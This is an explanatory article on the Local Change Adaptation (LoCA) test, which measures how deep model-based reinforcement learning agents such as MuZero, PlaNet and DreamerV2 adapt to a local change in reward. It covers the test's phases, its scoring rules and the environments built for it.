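# How well deep model-based reinforcement learning agents adapt to local changes in their environment

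## Background: why an agent that plans with a learned model should adapt quickly

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict its environment and uses those predictions to plan. In principle, when a small part of the environment changes, the agent can correct a few predictions and work out how the corrections affect the rest of its behavior.

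Deep model-based reinforcement learning, which applies this idea using neural networks, has reached very high scores on board games, video games and simulated robots since about 2018. Those scores don't establish whether the agents also have this flexibility. In 2020, researchers at Microsoft and Mila, the Quebec AI institute, published a test for it called the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. Over the next two years, three of the best-known agents, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, fell short of the ideal on versions of this test.

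### States, rewards and values

Suppose a delivery robot in a small town has to get from a depot to a customer, either by the north road, which takes three moves, or by the south road, which takes five. The robot's position is the state, and the direction it drives in is the action. Each move brings a numerical reward, which is 10 if the move reaches the customer and 0 otherwise. The dynamics of the environment determine which state follows from each state and action.

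The return of a trip is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) writes the return as Σ γ^i r_i, where r_i is the reward that arrives after i earlier moves. With γ = 0.9, a trip from the depot has a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 by the north road and 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.6 by the south road.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a given policy. For a robot that always goes north, the last junction before the customer has a value of 10, the junction before that has a value of 9, and the depot has a value of 8.1.

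### The blocked road

Now a tree falls across the last stretch of the north road. On its next trip, the robot discovers the tree when it reaches the junction just before the customer.

A model-free agent learns values or a policy from experience without learning to predict the environment. When the robot tries to drive on at the tree and gets no reward, it lowers its value for that move, but its values for the rest of the town still reflect earlier trips. In the simplest version, the value of taking the north road from the depot stays at 8.1, so the robot goes north again the next day, and the lower value spreads back one junction at a time. Sarsa(λ), the usual model-free baseline in this literature, adapts faster because it uses each unexpected result to update the values of the moves the agent has just made. But suppose the robot sometimes starts from a garage with a one-way exit onto each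 road, and the north exit used to be the better one. Trips from the depot never pass the garage, so even Sarsa(λ) doesn't update the garage's values on those trips. The robot has to start from the garage and fail before it learns to leave by the other exit.

A model-based agent learns a world model that predicts next states and rewards. After the robot encounters the tree, the model predicts that driving on from the last junction leads nowhere. The agent can then recompute every value in town. Going north from the depot now wastes two moves and gives a return of about 5.3, compared with 6.6 for the south road, so the robot goes south. The same computation makes it leave the garage by the south exit, although it has not been near the garage since the tree fell.

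One observation is enough only if it fully replaces the model's old prediction. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) describes simple model-based agents that move each prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest observation. Such an agent may need to visit the tree several times to adapt, but it still doesn't need to visit the garage.

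The blocked road is a local change, meaning a change of reward or dynamics in a small part of the state space that may alter the best action almost everywhere. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) uses the same example to illustrate a change that calls for instant re-planning. A cut in what the customer pays would be a local change of reward, and the same argument would apply.

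Van Seijen and colleagues borrow terms from neuroscience to describe model-free evaluation as retrospective, because it assigns credit to the actions that led to a reward, and model-based evaluation as prospective, because it assesses the futures now available. Their ideal model-based agent accurately predicts observations and rewards for any hypothetical sequence of actions, uses those predictions to work out the best action, and replans at every step with its latest model. They concede that real algorithms vary along several dimensions, so that labelling them model-free or model-based can stop being useful, and that quite different internal processes may produce similar behaviour.

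### How four agents use a learned model

Dyna is the oldest of the designs that matter here. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, presents it as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on a learned model of the world. Its best-known version, Dyna-Q, stores a value Q(S, A) for each action A in each state S. Lecture slides from McGill University (2022) set out the planning step: pick a state and an action at random, ask the model for a reward R and a next state S′, and apply the update

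Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

where α is a step size. This is the update of Q-learning, a standard model-free method, except that R and S′ come from the model. In the town, such updates lower the value of the north road junction by junction and eventually reach the garage, all while the robot stands at the depot. No planning comes between perception and action, as *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* explains; the agent acts on whatever its values currently recommend. Deep Dyna-Q replaces the tables with neural networks.

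PlaNet instead plans each time it chooses an action. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to control simulated robots from images. An encoder compresses the images into a latent state, a compact list of numbers. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a reward model predicts the reward from the latent state. To choose an action, PlaNet samples many action sequences of a fixed length, runs each through the model and adds up the predicted rewards. It then shifts its sampling towards the sequences with the highest totals and repeats the process for several rounds, a search procedure known as the cross-entropy method. It executes only the first action of the resulting plan, then observes the next image and plans again. PlaNet has no policy network or value network, so a corrected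 reward model can change its very next action. However, its planning ignores rewards beyond the end of the sampled sequences.

Dreamer (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019, *Dream to Control*) keeps a world model of this kind but replaces the search with two more networks, an actor that supplies the policy and a critic that supplies the value function. During training, the world model and the actor run forward for a fixed number of steps from latent states in the agent's past experience, without acting in the real environment. Each run produces an imagined trajectory. The critic learns to predict the return along these trajectories, including rewards past their end, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, classes this as background planning. The agent plans during training, so a change in the reward model affects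 its behaviour only after the actor and critic have trained on new trajectories.

DreamerV2, which researchers later evaluated on the LoCA test, follows the same scheme. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) specifies that the world model stays fixed while the actor and critic learn. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) give DreamerV3 a prediction horizon of 16 steps and a discount factor of 0.997. A reward 16 steps away therefore keeps about 95% of its weight, so in a long task much of the return that the actor learns to maximize comes from the critic's estimate, and comparatively little comes from rewards that the model predicts directly. DreamerV3 remains a common reference point, and *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on drone control, treats it as the representative world-model framework.

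MuZero combines a search with learned values. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides it into three functions. The representation function turns past observations into a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function estimates a policy and a value from any hidden state. MuZero uses these functions to run a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures through repeated simulations, with 800 per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. *OptionZero* (2025) breaks each simulation into selection, expansion and backup. During selection, the search follows promising actions to the edge of the tree. During expansion, it uses the dynamics function to add a new node there. During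 backup, it carries that node's estimated value back up the path to update the estimated values of the actions along it.

Older tree searches estimated the value of a new node by playing random moves to the end of the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) points out that MuZero instead uses its learned value function. Anything beyond the tree therefore affects the decision only through the value network, which learns from stored trajectories. MuZero trains its model only to predict rewards, values and policies over a few hypothetical steps. The model's hidden states don't have to match the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

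### Stored experience and forgetting

MuZero, PlaNet and Dreamer all train on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience as records of what it observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues give two reasons for this practice. First, the usual training methods for neural networks assume independent samples, but successive experiences are very similar, and sampling at random makes the training data less correlated. Second, replay reduces catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained only on new data loses predictions it learned earlier.

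An agent that keeps its model in a table does not have this problem, because changing one entry does not change the others. In a neural network the same weights serve many predictions, so training on one region can spoil the predictions for another. Once the robot has settled on the north road, nearly all its new experience comes from there. If the network trained only on that experience, its predictions for the south road would gradually get worse, and the robot needs those predictions when the tree falls. Training on old south-road trips from the buffer as well protects against this.

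A buffer has limited room, and the common first-in-first-out (FIFO) type drops the oldest items first. Until an item is dropped, it stays available for training, even if the world has changed since the agent recorded it. The buffer therefore preserves the robot's knowledge of the south road, but it also keeps records from when the north road was open.

### Habits, goals and the two-step task

Advocates of learned models have long expected them to help when circumstances change. Sutton reported that Dyna-Q was easy to adapt for changing environments. The PlaNet paper argues that learned dynamics need not depend on any one task and could therefore transfer to others. Lecture slides in McGill University's *Model-Based RL* (2026) point out that when parts of a problem change, other parts stay the same. The idea of using fast adaptation to test for planning comes from experiments on animals and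 people.

*Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the classic procedure, outcome devaluation, in rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without the lever, followed by an injection that makes it sick, so that it develops an aversion to them. A control rat gets the same pellets and injection, but on separate days. Both rats can then press the lever again, but no pellets arrive. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat with the aversion now presses less than the control, and a habit if it presses as much as before even though it would refuse the pellets.

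Withholding the pellets in the last stage is essential because the rat could otherwise learn from new experience that pressing the lever now leads to something unpleasant, which a model-free learner can also do. Without the pellets, the rat has to combine two facts it learned separately: the lever produces pellets, and pellets are now bad. The delivery robot at the garage also has to combine facts it learned separately. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* makes the parallel explicit by formulating devaluation as a reinforcement learning task with three phases. The food is worth 1 during training, its value then changes to −1, and a final phase measures the effect on behaviour.

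The same animal's behaviour can be goal-directed or habitual. Its responses are sensitive to devaluation of the reward after moderate training but tend not to be after extended training, a finding that *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off* credits to the psychologist Adams. Repetition is only part of the explanation. Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can produce a habit when rats press freely over long sessions. But rats were still goal-directed after roughly 1,054 rewarded presses when a 30-second tone signalled that pellets were available and only about half of the tones brought one. He suggests that a behaviour becomes a habit as its reward becomes predictable and the animal pays less attention to what it is doing.

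Current studies use gentler methods. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, the experimenters let mice fill up for 45 minutes on the flavour of drink they had earned by pressing, and mice with limited training then pressed less for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can be mistaken for habits when the devaluation is too weak. Similarly, before concluding that an artificial agent cannot plan around a change, researchers need to check that it had the chance to register the change.

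*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a two-step task that tests on every trial how people adapt to change. A person first chooses between two options. Each option leads 70% of the time to its own second-stage state and 30% of the time to the other option's state. The person then chooses again and may win money. The chance of winning drifts slowly between 25% and 75% throughout the task, so the person has to keep learning.

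Model-free and model-based learners respond in opposite ways when the first choice leads to the unusual state and the person wins, so these trials are the informative ones. Suppose the first-stage options are A and B, and A has led to the state that normally follows B. After a win, a model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A, because A ended in a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B leads to the rewarded state more often. If the win raises that state's estimated value by 10 pence, B's expected value rises by 7 pence and A's by only 3.

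Daw and colleagues ran 201 trials with each of 17 adults and found signs of both habit and planning. Reward made people more likely to repeat their first choice, as habit predicts, but the strength and direction of this effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. When they fitted a mixture of the two strategies to the choices, the median weight was 61% model-free and 39% model-based. Later work on artificial agents adopted the experiment's method, which infers the kind of learning from how behaviour changes after a carefully chosen event. Van Seijen and colleagues cite the experiment as the inspiration for their test.

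### Why performance on one fixed task does not settle the matter

Researchers usually judge model-based agents by sample efficiency, or how little experience an agent needs to do well on a task. Deep model-based agents have done very well by this measure. Hafner and colleagues reported that the first Dreamer averaged 823 on 20 control tasks after 5 million steps, while the best model-free agent averaged 786 after 100 million. A version of MuZero designed for sample efficiency reached a median of 731% of human performance on 57 Atari games, compared with 431% for the best earlier model-free agent with the same amount of experience.

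These are large gains, but nothing changes in the tasks while the agent learns, and a good score can have many causes. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports simulations in which model-based planning did not improve performance on the two-step task, so a participant's total winnings cannot show how that person chose. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that sample efficiency in deep reinforcement learning reflects generalization and exploration as well as the effect of the model, and that it gives little idea of how far an agent is from ideal planning. Wan and colleagues add that there is no general reason to expect a model to give an advantage on a single task, since learning a policy directly may be no slower than learning a model and then planning with it.

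In a small experiment on a grid of 25 by 4 cells, van Seijen and colleagues compared the model-free method Sarsa(λ) with an agent that learned a table of the dynamics and rewards and planned thoroughly with it. They handicapped the planner with an irrelevant random variable that made its state space five times larger. They measured regret, which adds up training steps in proportion to how often the agent failed to reach the better of two goals in time. When both agents learned from scratch, the planner's regret was about 33,000 steps and Sarsa(λ)'s was about 30,000, so Sarsa(λ) was slightly more sample-efficient. In another test, both agents first learned the task with a different reward at one goal, then trained only near that goal after its reward changed. After that training, the planner's regret was zero and Sarsa(λ)'s was about 15,000 steps.

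Planning with a learned model does not guarantee that an agent adapts well. Wan and colleagues tested three table-based agents that learned a model and planned with it. The agents performed about equally well on the original task, but after a local change in reward, only one found the new best policy using only experience from the changed region.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues explain why a fixed task can hide such differences. Doing well on a fixed task only requires the agent's model to be accurate along the route it already takes, whereas adapting to a local change requires the model to be accurate wherever the new best route might run. The delivery robot's model of the south road could be very wrong without reducing its reward, as long as the north road stays open.

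## Setting up and scoring a test of local adaptation

The LoCA setup is a controlled version of the blocked-road problem. The experimenter trains an agent on one task throughout an environment, then changes the reward in one small region and lets the agent experience only that region. The experimenter then tests whether the agent has also adapted its behaviour in the rest of the environment, which it did not visit while learning about the change.

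### The two tasks

A LoCA environment has two end points, T1 and T2. An episode, which is one attempt at the task, ends when the agent reaches either of them, and the experimenter then places the agent in a new starting state. In task A, the agent gets a reward of 4 for reaching T1, 2 for reaching T2, and 0 for every other move. In task B, the reward for reaching T1 drops to 1, while the other rewards, the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

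The T1-zone surrounds T1. The agent can enter the zone, but no action takes it out, so from inside it can reach no end point except T1. The delivery robot would face such a problem if it had two customers, and the one who paid more lived at the end of a one-way street and cut her payment from 4 to 1.

T2's reward is lower than T1's old reward but higher than its new one, so the cut makes T2 the better end point. But T1 still gives some reward in task B, so going there remains the best thing an agent can do inside the zone. An agent that does so keeps encountering the new reward.

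### How far the change reaches

The cut affects the best action in distant states only if distance does not outweigh the difference in reward. Suppose the agent is d₁ steps from T1 and d₂ steps from T2. In task A, T1 is the better destination when

4γ^(d₁ − 1) > 2γ^(d₂ − 1), or equivalently γ^(d₁ − d₂) > 1/2.

On the 25 by 4 grid, the discount factor γ is 0.97. In task A, T2 is worth half as much as T1. Since 0.97²² ≈ 0.512 and 0.97²³ ≈ 0.496, T1 is the better destination unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T2. In task B, T1 is worth half as much as T2, so T2 is the better destination unless it is at least 23 steps further away than T1.

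In task A, an agent in a cell 15 steps from T1 and 12 steps from T2 gets a return of 4 × 0.97¹⁴ ≈ 2.61 by going to T1 and 2 × 0.97¹¹ ≈ 1.43 by going to T2. In task B, the return for T1 falls to about 0.65 and the return for T2 stays the same, so the agent should go to T2 instead.

Few cells on this grid can keep the same best destination after the reversal, because no two cells are more than 27 moves apart. Even if T1 and T2 were in opposite corners, T2 would be the better destination in task A only from the five cells within two moves of it, and T1 would be better in task B only from the five cells closest to it. The best destination would change in the other 88 cells, except any in the T1-zone.

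The same arithmetic helps when designing a new LoCA environment. The margin is ln 2 / (−ln γ) steps, or about 23 for γ = 0.97 and about 69 for γ = 0.99. If the end points are much further apart than this, many states will have the same best destination in both tasks, and an agent could behave correctly in those states without adapting.

### The three phases

In Phase 1, the agent trains on task A, starting each episode in a state chosen at random from the whole state space. This phase must last long enough for the agent's performance to become near-optimal. The random starts give the agent experience of both end points and the routes to them, so a later failure cannot be due to the agent never having seen T2. Wan and colleagues note that other starting rules would also work if the agent still gathers experience from across the state space.

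In Phase 2, the reward at T1 drops from 4 to 1, and the agent receives no signal that anything has changed. Every training episode now starts inside the T1-zone, which the agent cannot leave, so it sees only that zone for the whole phase.

In Phase 3, the reward is the same as in Phase 2, but training episodes again start anywhere. The agent can now reach both end points and experience task B directly.

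At regular intervals, the experimenter pauses training, freezes what the agent has learned and runs evaluation episodes. The test is difficult because these episodes can start far outside the T1-zone even during Phase 2, so the experimenter may evaluate the agent far from where it is training. The 2020 version evaluated agents only in Phase 3, whereas the 2022 version evaluates them in every phase.

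Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues explain that, to do well in the Phase 2 evaluations, an agent has to retain what it learned in Phase 1 about the dynamics and rewards outside the T1-zone. It also has to replace its old estimate of the reward at T1, and the new estimate has to influence its choices in states it is no longer visiting. They describe two ways for the new information to affect those choices, which they call pushing and pulling. A Dyna agent pushes the information outwards by updating the values of distant states during training. PlaNet pulls it in by using the updated reward model when it searches from a distant state.

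### Why Phase 2 training stays inside the T1-zone

If training episodes in Phase 2 could start anywhere, a Sarsa(λ) agent would adapt to the new task without a model, just by trying it. The agent would head for T1 from all over the environment, receive 1 instead of 4, and lower its values along each route. Eventually it would value T2 more highly and go there instead. Wan and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning algorithms can adapt this way when they receive experience from the whole state space.

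When the same agent trains only inside the T1-zone, its values elsewhere stay out of date, so it heads for T1 as soon as an evaluation episode starts. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues think an agent without an internal world model cannot behave close to optimally in every state under these conditions.

The one-way boundary ensures that every agent's new experience comes from the same region. Without it, an agent that started each episode in the zone could still wander out, lower its values for the states just outside, then wander a little further in the next episode. An agent that explored a lot would spread the effect of the new reward to other states faster than one that explored little, so its score would partly measure exploration. The boundary also has to exist in Phase 1, because adding it only in Phase 2 would change the dynamics along with the reward.

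Freezing the agent during evaluation serves the same purpose as withholding the pellets in the devaluation experiments on rats. Phase 2 withholds experience from outside the zone, and an agent that kept learning would get that experience from the evaluation episodes.

Freezing has to cover the agent's network weights, world model and replay buffer. A frozen agent can still plan, so PlaNet can search for good actions with its frozen model. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that the test can be used on any algorithm with separate training and evaluation modes, and that most modern algorithms have them.

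The agent gets no signal when the task changes, so it can't take the shortcut of deleting its stored experience or starting a fresh set of predictions at that moment. Wan and colleagues use this lack of a signal to distinguish the LoCA setup from transfer learning, in which the agent knows which task it is solving. The setup also differs from much work on continual learning, in which an agent has to stay good at its old tasks. In LoCA, only performance on the current task counts, and the agent has to give up part of what it learned in task A.

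These restrictions are meant to isolate one ability, and they make the environment artificial. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues stress that the setup is an analytical tool, not a benchmark. It also requires the experimenter to be able to place the agent in a chosen state at the start of each episode. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) observes that, because of these resets, the setup doesn't show how an agent would cope with continuous experience.

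### The LoCA regret

In the 2020 version of the test, evaluation episodes start in a small area roughly midway between T1 and T2. The score, called the top-terminal fraction, is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the end point with the higher reward within a time limit. In Phase 3, that end point is T2.

The LoCA regret adds up the shortfall from 1 over Phase 3:

LoCA regret = Σₖ n (1 − fₖ)

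where n is the number of training steps between evaluations and fₖ is the top-terminal fraction at evaluation k. Suppose an experimenter evaluates an agent every 1,000 steps, beginning at the start of Phase 3, and the fractions are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and then 1 from there on. The regret is 1,000 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 1,400 steps. An agent that failed in every episode for 1,400 steps and then succeeded in every episode would have the same regret.

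If an agent works out during Phase 2 that it should go to T2, it succeeds at the first evaluation, before any new experience outside the zone, and its regret is 0. Any other agent has to learn this during Phase 3, and its regret grows until it does.

The time limit is meant to exclude agents that reach T2 only after wandering about. Van Seijen and colleagues set it close to the time an optimal policy needs. The limit makes the fraction stricter than a count of where episodes end, but it makes the score depend on the experimenter's choice of limit. If the best route takes 10 steps and an agent always takes 12, its fraction is 0 with a limit of 11 and 1 with a limit of 13.

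### Scores for agents of known type

Before applying the regret to MuZero, van Seijen and colleagues tested it on several table-based agents whose inner workings they knew, including the Sarsa(λ) agent and the handicapped planner already compared on the 25 by 4 grid. One group of planners recomputed all its values until they stopped changing, while another made only one value update per step. Some planners had irrelevant features in their state, and others learned their models more slowly.

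| Agent | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---:|
| Full planning | 0 |
| Full planning, slow learning | 0 |
| Full planning, irrelevant features | 0 |
| One value update per step | 1.72 |
| One value update per step, irrelevant features | 15.67 |
| Sarsa(0.95), model-free | 14.92 |
| Q-learning, model-free | 39.52 |

The zeros show that the test can detect good planning even in an agent that learns slowly or has a poor description of its state. Such an agent has all of Phases 1 and 2 to get its model right. One reviewer of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues objected that the zeros therefore show only that Phase 2 was long enough for the handicapped models to catch up. That is correct, and the researchers made Phase 2 long so that slow model learning would not lower the score of an agent that plans well.

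Agents that plan only a little lack this protection. The agent that makes one value update per step can have an accurate model by the end of Phase 2 but still have old values for much of the grid, which it has to correct in Phase 3. Irrelevant features split each cell into several states with separate values, so the agent has many more values to correct, and its regret rises about ninefold.

The two model-free agents also differ, with Q-learning's regret more than two and a half times that of Sarsa(0.95). Sarsa(0.95) has a λ of 0.95, which is high enough for an unexpected result to change values far back along the route, while basic Q-learning updates only the value of the latest move.

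The meta-review of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the regret correctly distinguished known model-based agents from known model-free ones. The table supports this for the full planners, but the two groups overlap at intermediate scores, where a model-based agent with irrelevant features scored slightly worse than the model-free Sarsa(0.95). A regret of 0 shows that the agent propagated the new reward across the grid, but a regret of 15,000 steps could come from an agent with no model or one that hardly uses its accurate model.

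### Replacing the regret with a verdict

The reviewers of van Seijen and colleagues' 2020 paper had already questioned the top-terminal fraction. One pointed out that an agent might adapt very quickly to slightly suboptimal behaviour and still have a very large regret. The same reviewer doubted that every complex task would have an obvious equivalent of reaching the right end point in time, and suggested rescaling the reward instead of using the fraction.

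Two years later, Wan and colleagues, including van Seijen, kept the two tasks and the T1-zone but replaced the regret with a different way of scoring agents, for three reasons.

They first objected that the regret depends considerably on settings such as the time limit and exactly where evaluation starts. They also found that it works poorly in random environments. If the agent's actions sometimes fail, even an optimal policy can reach the wrong end point by chance, so an agent that adapts perfectly may have a regret above 0.

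Wan and colleagues' most fundamental objection was to Phase 3 itself. Once the agent trains across the whole environment again, its speed of improvement depends on much besides the model, which is also the weakness of sample efficiency as a measure. A model cannot explain the gap between Q-learning and Sarsa(0.95) in the 2020 results, for example. They conclude that whether regret is zero is informative, but that how far it exceeds zero is little evidence about model-based learning.

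Their version therefore measures the average return over the evaluation episodes and compares it with the return of the best policy for the current task. In principle the episodes start anywhere in the state space, so the experimenter no longer has to choose an area in the middle. The average return also handles random environments without difficulty, since bad luck lowers the optimal policy's return as well. The comparison leads to one of three outcomes:

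| Return in Phase 1 | Return in Phase 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | Near-optimal | Adaptive |
| Near-optimal | Below near-optimal | Non-adaptive |
| Below near-optimal | Any | No verdict |

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) uses the same three outcomes and also includes experiments on versions with noisy rewards and a slippery T1-zone.

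Applying this rule requires knowing the optimal return. Researchers can compute it in a small grid, but they estimate it in larger environments. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues train a reliable learning method on each task, with starts across the whole state space, and use the level at which its performance settles. Wan and colleagues obtained the estimate from Sarsa(λ) for one set of experiments. A model-free agent can provide the estimate because, when used this way, it experiences task B across the whole state space.

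The rule doesn't specify how close to optimal an agent has to come. An agent that learns task A perfectly and never changes still goes to T1 in Phase 2. It clearly fails, because it receives 1 instead of a possible 2, which is about half the optimal return if the end points are equally far away. An average of 85% would be harder to classify. It could also come from a mixture of runs that adapted fully and runs that did not adapt at all, so it helps to look at individual runs along with the average.

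Wan and colleagues used explicit cut-offs to choose an agent's settings. For linear models, they first kept the settings that reached 90% of the optimal return at the end of Phase 1, then picked the one with the best return at the end of Phase 2. For PlaNet and DreamerV2, they looked for settings that exceeded 80% in both Phases 1 and 3, then picked the one that did best over all of Phase 2. These rules gave each agent a good chance to pass, which makes a failure more convincing.

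Among agents that score below the threshold, a higher return does not mean that an agent came closer to adapting. In one experiment by Wan and colleagues, Sarsa(λ) earned more in Phase 2 than two planners with table-based models. Sarsa(λ) kept going to T1 and collecting a reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth without reaching either end point.

The result also depends on when in Phase 2 the experimenter measures performance. Wan and colleagues give the agent a long period of training to reach near-optimal return and do not judge it on how quickly it gets there. Alver and colleagues treat quick adaptation as a separate challenge. The whole learning curve is more informative than its highest point, since some agents with very large replay buffers in an experiment by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues came close to optimal early in Phase 2 and then got worse as training continued.

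### When the test gives no verdict, and how Phase 3 helps

If only Phase 2 is scored, an agent that performed poorly in Phase 1 could appear to adapt without changing at all. Wan and colleagues encountered this with a version of Dyna that used a linear model. When they set its rate of random actions to 10%, the agent explored so little that in most runs it learned to go only to T2 in Phase 1. T2 was the wrong choice in task A but became the right one when the reward at T1 dropped, so the agent performed well in Phase 2 by continuing to go there.

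Under the 2022 rules, scoring an agent no longer requires Phase 3, and later experiments by Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues have only two phases. Phase 3 is still useful for diagnosing an agent that fails in Phase 2. If the agent becomes near-optimal once it can train everywhere on task B, it can learn the task and change its behaviour, so its difficulty is in adapting from local experience.

If the agent's performance stays below near-optimal even after long training in Phase 3, there are other possible causes. Wan and colleagues suggest that the agent might be unable to perform well on task B whatever experience it receives. Alternatively, its designers may have assumed that the environment never changes. For example, many agents gradually reduce their learning rate or exploration during training, and may be able to learn little by the time the reward changes. The experimenter can often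 fix either problem by adjusting the settings, and should try this before attributing the failure to the agent's model or planning.

### Adding the T1-zone to an existing environment

Turning an ordinary environment into a LoCA test requires two separate goals, a one-way boundary, and control over where episodes start. The boundary seems the hardest part, and a reviewer of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues argued that many environments would not permit it. Atari games, for instance, have to restart from the beginning.

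Wan and colleagues describe a simple way to keep an agent inside the T1-zone that works in any environment whose software lets a user set the state. A small program runs between the agent and the environment. Whenever an action would take the agent out of the zone, the program returns it to the state it was in before the action, so the action has no effect from the agent's point of view. The environment's original code does not change.

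Researchers have built LoCA versions of several standard environments:

| Environment | What the agent observes | T1-zone | Where evaluation starts in the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 25 by 4 | Its cell | Cells around T1 | Anywhere |
| Mountain Car | Position and velocity | Last stretch before the hilltop | Small area between T1 and T2 |
| MiniGrid, 8 by 8 | An image of the grid | 2 by 2 cells in a corner | Anywhere |
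| Reacher | A 64 by 64 pixel image | Circle around one target | Anywhere outside the T1-zone |

The grid world is the simplest of these. Wan and colleagues made it less predictable by replacing the agent's chosen action with a random one 25% of the time. They trained each agent for 100,000 steps in Phase 1 and 50,000 steps in each later phase, and evaluated it over 100 episodes every 500 steps. They repeated the experiment 10 times.

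### Mountain Car

In the Mountain Car problem, a car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth until it has enough speed. The state consists of the car's position x and velocity v, so researchers can plot an agent's values and predicted rewards for the whole state space on a two-dimensional chart.

T1 is the top of the hill, which the car reaches when its position x > 0.5 and its velocity v > 0. The T1-zone is the stretch just before it, where x is between 0.4 and 0.5 and v is between 0 and 0.07. A car that starts to roll backwards has a negative velocity and would leave the zone, so the boundary has to prevent this as well.

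T2 is the bottom of the valley, but the car also has to be almost at rest there. The exact condition is

(x + 0.52)² + 100v² ≤ 0.07².

A stationary car meets this condition at any position between −0.59 and −0.45. A car at the bottom of the valley meets it only if its speed is no more than 0.007. Without the speed limit, a car building momentum for the hill could end its episode at T2 by passing through the valley.

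One reviewer of the paper by van Seijen and colleagues considered task B too easy, since the bottom of the valley is close to where a car would naturally end up. Easiness is useful here because an agent is less likely to fail for reasons unrelated to adaptation. But it is a further reason to check that the agent preferred the hilltop in Phase 1.

The discount factor is 0.99, so the best destination reverses wherever the distances to the end points differ by less than 69 steps. Evaluation episodes start with the car roughly midway between the end points, at a position between −0.2 and −0.1 and with a speed of at most 0.01. Wan and colleagues kept this small starting area from the 2020 version, although their own rules recommend using the whole state space, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also kept it in their later experiments. A near-optimal return on Mountain Car therefore gives more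 information about starts in the middle than about the rest of the state space.

Training takes longer than on the grid. Wan and colleagues trained a neural-network version of Dyna for 1.5 million steps in each of Phases 1 and 2. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues doubled Phase 2 to 3 million steps and ended any episode that reached 500 steps.

### MiniGrid

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues built a LoCA version of MiniGrid to combine image input with a very small environment. The agent is a red triangle on an 8 by 8 grid and can move forward, turn left or turn right. T1 is in the top-left corner and T2 in the bottom-right, and both are green. The T1-zone is a 2 by 2 block of cells around T1.

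There are 64 cells and the agent can face in 4 directions, which gives 256 states. In Phase 2 the agent can train in at most 16 of them. Because there are only 256 states, the researchers could inspect the reward that the agent's model predicted in each one. The agent sees only pixels and has to learn from them where it is.

Phase 1 lasts 300,000 steps and Phase 2 lasts 1.5 million. The long second phase gives the agent ample time to adapt, but also to forget the 240 states it no longer visits.

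### Reacher

Reacher is a simulated arm with two connected bars. The agent controls how fast the joints turn and tries to place the tip of the arm on a circular target. In the original version, the target's position changes with each episode, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the tip is on the target. Wan and colleagues added a second target and fixed the two in opposite corners of the image. They drew a one-way boundary around one target, which served as T1.

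Every episode in this version lasts exactly 1,000 steps, even if the agent reaches a target. The agent collects reward for as long as the tip stays on a target. Wan and colleagues stayed close to the original design so that they could reuse most of the settings that PlaNet's and DreamerV2's developers had found to work well. This reduces the risk that an agent fails because of poor tuning.

The reward per step has the same effect as the single rewards in the other environments. The score is not discounted, so in task A an agent that reaches T1 after d₁ steps and stays there earns 4 × (1,000 − d₁), while one that reaches T2 after d₂ steps and stays there earns 2 × (1,000 − d₂). T1 is better unless it takes more than 500 steps to reach. According to Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, reaching a target takes only about 25 actions on average, so T1 is almost always the best destination in task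 A. In task B, an agent outside the zone earns nearly 2,000 by going to T2 and nearly 1,000 by going to T1. An agent that has not adapted should therefore score about half the maximum.

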